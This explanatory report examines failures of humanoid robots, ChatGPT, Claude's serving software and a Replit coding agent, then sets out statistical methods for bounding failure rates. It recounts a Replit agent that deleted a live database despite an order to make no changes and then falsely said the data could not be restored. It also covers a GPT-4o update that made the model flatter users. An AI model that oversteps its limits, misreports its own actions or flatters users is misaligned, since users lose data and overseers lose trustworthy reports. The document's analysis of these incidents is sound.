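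*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another approach, in which the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has a wider base and a shorter distance to fall. The robot must still detect the person early enough to kneel, and in a busy warehouse it might spend much of the day kneeling.

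Reaching the stop control can also be dangerous. In both Shaanxi and Russia, staff grabbed a moving robot, which put them within range of its arms and legs. Zhou told Hu that at some shows the emergency stop is in an awkward place or the operator has had little practice with it. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on controllers that cope with falls and broken hardware is growing, but that safety standards lag behind the technology.

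### The Figure AI lawsuit

A robot can also injure someone by hitting them too hard. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, expressed this concern in a complaint he filed in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

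Gruendel alleges that in internal impact tests, Figure AI's F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports a quarter of an inch. Figure AI replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations were false and that it would discredit them in court.

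The complaint is a court document, but it presents one side's claims. Even if the test result is accurate, it describes what the robot can do, not how often it would do it near a person. The force of a blow also depends heavily on what the robot hits and how quickly it stops. Suppose that a robot's forearm acts like a 2 kg mass moving at 3 metres per second. If it stops within 5 millimetres, the average force is 1,800 newtons. If padding stretches the stop to 50 millimetres, the force is only 180 newtons. Gruendel's claim would therefore mean more with the speed, posture and padding used in the tests. (Limits on contact force come up again with safety standards.)

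Failures are a greater concern if the robots work in homes, where there are no fences or trained operators. Thubron reports that Figure AI forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots would be in factories and homes by 2029.

### Workplace records

Accidents with older industrial robots are better documented. On 25 January 1979, a robot at a Ford factory in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had gone to fetch parts by hand after a problem with the automated inventory system (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). A jury later awarded his family $10 million. The robot kept working while a person was in its way, much as the dancing robots did decades later. Factories responded to this danger by putting robots behind fences, with interlocks that keep the machine off while a gate is open.

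Interlocks can fail too. On 5 February 2019, an American worker went inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck him and ruptured his intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces the account from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. The interlock may have let the arm move because the door was shut, as if no one were inside, but this is an inference, since OSHA's four-sentence summary doesn't explain why the arm moved.

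American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. Workplace injuries are therefore more likely to appear in official records than injuries at a show. But the duty covers only employees, so it would not have applied to the young boy whom a security robot ran over in July 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

### The missing register

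Service robots have no public register comparable to NHTSA's crash reports for driverless cars. Existing collections depend on the press and repeat its mistakes, and a count of their entries would mix injuries, frights and untested claims. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* attributes the Xiangyang injury to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although a staff member was steering the robot. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* classes Gruendel's allegations as an incident while acknowledging that no harm had yet occurred. NDTV listed an elderly woman's trip to hospital in Macau among safety incidents with Unitree robots, but police told the news agency Lusa that the robot frightened her and never touched her, as Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) reported.

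Other accidents probably never reach the press. The Xiangyang case drew wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after the injury, when the family and the companies were still arguing over compensation. If they had settled in the first week, the case might have stayed unknown.

The number of hours the robots worked is even less certain. Between November 2025 and early June 2026, robots injured at least five people at Chinese shows: the girl in Xiangyang, the spectator in Chengdu, and the boys in Shaanxi, Linyi and Urumqi. Analysts cited by Sol put humanoid installations in 2025 at about 15,000 worldwide, more than 85 percent of them in China. If 13,000 robots each worked one hour a week over those 29 weeks, there was about one reported injury per 75,000 hours. If they each worked 40 hours a week, there was about one per 3 million hours. The true rate could lie outside that range, because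 some injuries went unreported and many of the robots never performed in public.

Production is also rising quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Injuries could therefore rise next year even if each robot is no more dangerous than before.

Insurers have the same problem. Luo Sikai, a lawyer whom Hu interviewed, said that they have almost no past claims from which to set prices, and that manufacturers may be unwilling to share data on models that change quickly. He added that after a road accident in China, the traffic police issue a formal finding of who was at fault. Robot injuries usually have no such neutral investigator, so victims have to go to court. The case can then settle without anyone publishing the cause.

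One reliable account is enough to show that a type of failure is possible, and some remedies do not depend on knowing how often it happens. Before letting a crowd in, an operator can test whether a robot stops mid-kick, and a manufacturer can prevent the balance software from starting when the robot's feet are off the ground.

A pilot scheme in Beijing requires safety officers and electronic boundaries at commercial robot shows, Hu reports. Experts told China News Weekly that accident reporting should be mandatory for robots in public places. China's industry ministry has also proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would give every humanoid a tamper-proof identifier, which would help investigators trace a robot that hit someone. Calculating a failure rate would also require the hours each robot had worked, which none of the measures Global Times lists would record.

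## Investigated failures of chatbots and language-model agents

A chatbot conversation leaves a much better record than a robot's dance in a shopping mall, because both sides of the exchange are already text and the company that runs the model usually has a copy. But few outsiders can read that record, and no American agency is responsible for publishing the probable cause of chatbot failures, as the NTSB is for crashes. The public learns about these failures mainly from lawsuits, companies' voluntary reports on their own mistakes, and users' posts about what happened to them.

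### Safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he talked to it about suicide, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

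The family also alleges that OpenAI's own software detected the danger. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, written in support of the family by Orlins, a public defender, gives figures from the complaint. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April.

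OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, the company blamed his "misuse" of the product and argued that he had broken terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to Orlins. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". The chat logs OpenAI relied on are under seal, so outsiders cannot check which passages each side left out.

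Both sides could be right about what the chatbot wrote, because the same user's chats could contain a hundred correct referrals and several dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

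OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its statement did not explain the mechanism in detail, but a likely one is that the model's input changes. The model's weights stay fixed during a chat, but it computes each reply from the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, that input is full of the chatbot's own earlier replies, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive. If most of the safety training used short exchanges, it would prepare the model poorly for such an input.

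Long use is also dangerous even if the model's safeguards don't weaken during a conversation, because the model has more chances to fail. If each of 377 messages about self-harm had an independent 1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 98 percent. To distinguish weakening safeguards from the effect of repetition, researchers would need to measure whether the failure rate per message rises as a conversation gets longer, which they can't do by asking each question once in a new chat.

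OpenAI also admitted that some content got past its filters, usually because the classifier, a separate program that rates content for danger, scored it too low. The company has to choose the score at which the software steps in. By the complaint's figures, a threshold of 90 percent would have caught 23 of Raine's messages, and one of 50 percent would have caught 181. But a lower threshold also interrupts more people who are in no danger. Uber made a similar trade-off when it delayed hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Even a high score might not have led to human review, because the review OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm others.

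The combination of a boy in crisis and months of very heavy chatbot use seems to have been rare. Nobody outside the conversation is known to have intervened during those months, and the public learned of the case four and a half months after his death.

OpenAI has since changed the model and the software around it. It said that GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, gave at least 25 percent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes sending sensitive conversations to safer models and giving users more access to crisis hotlines. The company later addressed risks that build up gradually. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message can look harmless until someone reads it with the earlier ones. The company now gives the model short summaries of safety-related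 context. OpenAI reported that safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant, a more recent default model. That figure comes from the company's own tests and, because it is relative, doesn't show how many unsafe answers remain.

Neither the Raine case nor the related suits against OpenAI appear to have reached a verdict. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint management and paused them until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. In August, another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about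 safety. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) add that four new private suits will probably join the coordinated cases.

### An update that changed the model for everyone

The Raine plaintiffs and others accuse ChatGPT of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or at risk. OpenAI had publicly admitted in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o made the model severely sycophantic. The update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on 24 April, 13 days after Raine's death, so this particular update cannot have contributed to it.

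The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write several responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

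The update passed most of its tests before release. It generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

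Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. In a commentary on OpenAI's account, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, considered this decision the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025). The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

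More fundamentally, the A/B test was weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that users liked. A model that flattered people too much would do well in both training and the test. Including more users would have made the result more precise, but the test would have been no better at detecting the flattery.

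OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days and full removal about five. This was much faster than any of Waymo's recalls, but even a few days' exposure was very large because ChatGPT had an audience of 500 million people a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

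Sycophantic answers were common for users during those days, but a release that went this wrong was rare, so exposure is most naturally measured in updates. OpenAI counted only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, far too few to estimate how often an update will fail. The number of people harmed is also unknown, because OpenAI described the change in behaviour but not what users did afterwards.

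After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to try some updates on volunteers first. These changes address the faulty launch decision, but they are less certain to catch the next unwanted trait, because someone still has to think of testing for it or notice it during manual testing.

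### Faults in the serving software

A model can also fail without any change to its weights if the software that serves it has a fault. This software sends each request to a suitable computer, runs the model's calculations and picks the next token. In August and early September 2025, three such faults made answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

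The first fault appeared on 5 August, when about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a new version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fault was much rarer on other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and affecting less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

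In late August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The setting affected three models for four to nine days.

The other fault was in how the software chooses a token. It ranks the most probable candidates, splitting the work across many chips. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so parts of the system could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic's engineers had worked around a version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different bug in a fast, approximate ranking method. That method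 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a 1,000-question test correctly when it works normally, and 60 percent on the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are sent to the wrong server, its expected score falls by only 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 16 percent are sent there, the expected drop is 3.2 points, which is much easier to detect, provided that the test runs on the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

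Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual mix of good and bad feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made a single cause hard to find. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared, and the fix reached the last cloud platform on 18 September.

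The company also switched to an exact ranking method, added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. Even so, a similar episode followed between March and April 2026, when three separate changes to Claude Code led to six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected a different share of users at a different time. The changes were to the product built around the model and again did not affect the weights.

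The harm in both episodes was mostly bad answers and wasted work, but the same kind of fault could be more serious. If the dropped token would have started a refusal, the model would have had to begin its answer differently. Anthropic's account describes no such case, though a safety test of the weights alone could not rule one out.

### An agent with too much access

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, spent several days using it to build an application, posting his progress on X. The agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

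The main public record is Lemkin's posts and screenshots, along with a reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent generated an explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces a plausible account of its actions in the same way that it produces any other text. The log of commands would be better evidence. The agent also generated a statement that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

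Lemkin's order to stop was only text in the model's input. It made a deletion less likely, but no software enforced it, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. If the agent had only had access to a practice copy, the same mistake would have done far less damage. The solid barriers that engineers recommend around kicking robots also limit harm without relying on the robot to work correctly.

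Lemkin discovered the loss almost at once because he was using the application. Within days, Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also promised easier restoration from backups and a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The posts are not enough to determine how rare such deletions were, because they give neither the number of sessions that Replit's agents had run nor the number of users who had lost data without writing about it.

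In 2026, agents that laboratories were testing also reached real outside systems. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents, Bernard and Hendrix report.

### Why these failures are harder to investigate than crashes

Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, while Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months. A slower failure leaves far more time to intervene, but that time is useful only if someone can see the failure happening and has the authority to act. A car's software must handle most emergencies alone, whereas a chatbot company could, in principle, have a person look at a worrying conversation the next morning, with some loss of privacy for the user.

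The harm a chatbot's answer causes also depends on who reads it. A car moving at 39 mph is dangerous to any pedestrian, but the same paragraph about suicide may help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis. A tester who sees only the answer therefore cannot always tell whether it is a failure. The dependence on the reader also makes the cause of harm harder to prove. Investigators can calculate whether a car would have stopped if it had braked a second earlier, but they cannot determine how seven months of a boy's life would have gone with a different chatbot.

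Whether a chatbot's text leads to harm may depend on another person's choices. In one of the suits filed in October 2026, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A court would have to decide both what the chatbot wrote and what she intended.

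Chatbot operators seldom observe the harm. A driverless car's sensors usually register a collision, even if the software misinterprets it, as Cruise's did. When a chatbot's user dies, the conversation stops, and the log looks the same as if the person had lost interest. The company may find out only when a relative, a journalist or a lawyer contacts it. It can search its stored conversations for similar cases, or replay them through a new model, but it must first know what to look for.

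It should be easier to establish what an agent did than how a chatbot conversation affected a person. Agents are closer to cars in this respect, because their commands have immediate effects, the software can log each one, and the victim often notices quickly.

The public record is also selective. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their accounts of the 2025 faults, and Anthropic noted that it does not usually share so much technical detail. Other companies may have had similar faults without disclosing them. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more, at least to the lawyers involved. The plaintiffs who asked the court to coordinate the ChatGPT cases expected to review terabytes of OpenAI's data.

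## How much testing without a failure can prove

The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases can search OpenAI's data for failures they already know about. A developer preparing a release, however, has usually run a long test without seeing a failure and needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

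(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 queries without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles a billion queries a day would give three million harmful answers daily.

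A system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that a passing system is below the bound also depends on how likely it was to be below the bound before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. If a company tests twenty versions with failure rates exactly at the bound, one will pass on average.

The same rule gives the exposure each kind of system needs. The car's benchmark is the 2013 US fatality rate for human driving, and the other two rates are round numbers for illustration.

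| System | Rate to rule out | Exposure needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Service robot | One severe injury per million hours | 3 million hours |
| Language model | One harmful failure per 100 million conversations | 300 million conversations |

The first row comes from the best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. A hundred robots working around the clock would need about 3.4 years for theirs.

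Conversations are easier to produce. If each takes a minute, 10,000 copies of a model could finish 300 million in three weeks, with software playing the users. Judging them is harder. A program that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would flag about 30,000 of them, and people would have to check each one before anyone could report that the test found no failures. If the program also missed half of the real failures, the test would need twice as many conversations to support the same bound.

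Testing for less severe failures takes much less driving. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a developer would need only about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to support a claim that its cars do no worse. A developer can therefore learn a lot about crashes from an ordinary test programme, but almost nothing about deaths.

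Driving 275 million miles is also enough only if nobody dies. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent takes far more miles, because a count of *x* random events typically varies by about √*x*. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would have to record 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for their fleet of 100 cars.

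Proving that a car is slightly safer than human drivers also takes a long time. If its true fatality rate were 20 percent lower, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show it. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the car, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance at 95 percent confidence.

### Earlier results on software reliability

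Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long before anyone tested a robotaxi. Two papers from 1993 concluded that even clever use of test data could not avoid it.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

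Reliability growth models use the history of finding and fixing bugs to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first bug was removed and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

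Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. In tests of one command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.7 times as long took nearly 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, and showing by testing that it has not requires running the repaired software for a long time.

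Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is 50 percent. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the program will survive the next million. To conclude after such a test that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours, the observer would essentially have to believe it before the test began.

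Redundancy does not remove the problem either. A company can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, three unreliable ones could make a very reliable system. In experiments, the gain was much smaller, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. A language model that checks another's answers may likewise miss the same errors, particularly if both learned from similar text.

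Testing can still verify some targets. At an average speed of 25 mph, human drivers have a fatality rate of about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli reserved the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours, so the human rate falls just outside that range, and a large fleet can drive enough hours to test whether self-driving cars match it. They also found that testing could show that very slow systems meet extreme targets if engineers could run the tests much faster than real time. A chatbot is closer to that case than an aircraft is, although Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether each output is correct can take longer than producing it.

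Littlewood and Strigini advised against depending on software for such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidance at the time took the same approach. It ruled out assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate safety mechanisms.

### What prior evidence buys

Before companies put a car on the road, they simulate it, inspect its design and test its parts. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to count that earlier evidence along with the road miles.

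Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. When a test shows no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few engineers could defend all of them. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design target. It then finds the starting probabilities that fit this belief but give the least favourable result.

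Suppose a company designs its car to have a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human one, and is 90 percent confident before testing that the car meets this target. It wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10 percent of the probability is on a car only just worse than a human driver, since that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. The odds that the car meets its target start at 9 to 1 and must rise to 19 to 1 to reach 95 percent, so the miles driven without a fatality have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.

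Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds that the car is the good one, because the bad one would have been more likely to kill someone. After *n* such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(*n* × 1.08/100 million). That factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. If the company starts only 10 percent confident that the car is the good one, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

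If one death occurs during the test, the formula from Zhao and colleagues raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. The increase is so large because they allow for the possibility that a good car is almost perfect, with as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles, which makes a single death very strong evidence against the car being good. Prior confidence in a car therefore reduces the miles a company must drive if the test is free of deaths, but greatly increases them if a death occurs.

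The main dispute is whether anyone can justify the 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, its expected chance of success on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 percent this way, a company would need eight earlier cars, all known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and no company has even one.

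Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source, a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable for a fault such as a frozen computer, but less convincing when the subsystem has to recognize what is happening around the car. Cruise's rule of pulling over after a side collision was also simple, and a car following it dragged a pedestrian along the road.

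In a December 2025 post to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the method's developers argued that counting prior evidence is more realistic than ignoring it, but that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on the confidence a company had beforehand. A company building a service robot could base some of that confidence on motors too weak to break a bone. Such confidence is much harder to justify for a language model, because the filters around the model are usually learned systems as well, and no simple device can recognise every dangerous paragraph.

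### When the software changes

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test miles support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and gets new software every three months covers about 26 million miles per version. If no one dies in those miles, they support an upper bound of about 11.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

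Companies want to count the old version's miles as evidence that an updated version is safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles the update would need if the first version had already driven its 69 million. If engineers are certain that the update is no worse, they need no more testing. If they are 99 percent sure, they need about 19 million more clean miles, and if they are 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original requirement because the company no longer has direct confidence that the new version meets the design target, only a rather weak belief that it is no worse than the old one.

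The same calculation applies when a car starts driving in a new city. Being 99 percent confident in every Waymo update would be hard to defend after the August 2025 release led the company's cars to drive past school buses.

### When trials repeat each other

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and a large test can contain fewer of these than it seems. Suppose a developer writes three million prompts and samples 100 answers to each, 300 million in total. If failures occur at random from one answer to the next, all 300 million answers are independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100 million. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the 99 extra answers per prompt add no information, and the upper bound is one in a million.

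Real models fall between these cases, so a developer has to decide whether to spend its budget on more prompts or on more answers per prompt. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when their cars share roads and weather.

The trials must also resemble real use, so 300 million ordinary conversations are more useful evidence about accidental harm than about deliberate misuse.

### A failure rate made up of situations

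Even when the trials are independent, one number can hide very different risks. Imagine that a driverless car meets a certain situation, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, once in 100,000 miles. It mishandles this one time in five. Its failure rate from this cause is

1/100,000 × 1/5 = 2 failures per million miles.

Now suppose that the company drives 100,000 test miles. It should expect 0.2 failures, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. In nearly half of the tests of this length that end without a failure, the car never meets the situation. The rule of three still gives a correct bound, 30 failures per million miles, but this is 15 times the true rate and does not show that officers at junctions are the problem.

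The company could learn much more by separately estimating how often the triggering situation occurs and how often the car mishandles it, then multiplying the two. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this method, which comes from ISO 21448, an international standard for driving hazards that arise even when no part has broken. If each estimate has 97.5 percent confidence, their product has at least 95 percent.

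Ordinary driving logs can supply the first number, even if people drove the cars. A test track can supply the second. If the car fails one time in five, 14 staged encounters have about a 96 percent chance of exposing the fault, while on the road the same chance would take roughly 1.6 million miles. (Importance sampling uses simulation to gain a similar advantage.)

This saving depends on staging the situation realistically. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the parking-lot tests in Austin, perhaps because a parking lot lacks whatever makes the software fail on a real street.

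The split also explains why a failure rate can change when the software does not. If the company expands to a city where officers direct traffic ten times as often, the rate from this cause rises from 2 to 20 per million miles. For a chatbot, the important difference may be between users. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is with someone in a suicidal crisis, and that the model gives a dangerous answer in one in 1,000 of those conversations. Its overall rate is then one in 100 million, but the rate for users in crisis is 100,000 times higher.

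### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Engineers can stage only the situations they have thought of, but they can estimate the probability that the next situation they observe will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

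If test drivers record 1,000 unusual events of 400 kinds, and 120 of those kinds occur only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 120/1,000, or 12 percent. Dividing by the 400 kinds, which would give 30 percent, is a common mistake. The method works because an event picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 percent chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

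Encountering a situation once may not be enough to train or test a system on it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. A company could set that number at 20, for example, and have the system hand over to a person when it detects that it is in one of these situations.

The result depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. In April 2026 Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs, and in May they drove between cones into a closed lane. Engineers who filed these separately, rather than together under "construction zone," would have counted a new kind of failure in May and expected more. The estimate also gives the frequency of new events but not their severity, and it assumes that the next miles will resemble the last ones.

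A heavy-tailed set of hazards contains so many rare kinds that together they cause much of the risk. Koopman (2018) shows why this matters in *Software Risk and Autonomy* by comparing two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. In the first there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the car would meet each kind about ten times, and engineers could fix them all.

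The second world has 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion test miles would again produce about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all would be of different kinds, and they would cover only 1 percent of the kinds that exist. If engineers perfectly fixed every one they found, the average distance between surprises would grow from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two test programmes would report the same failure rate, but their Good-Turing estimates would differ. The estimate would be close to zero in the first world, where almost no kind of failure would appear exactly once, and about 99 percent in the second. A company that publishes only its total number of incidents therefore leaves out the information needed to judge whether fixing them one at a time can work.

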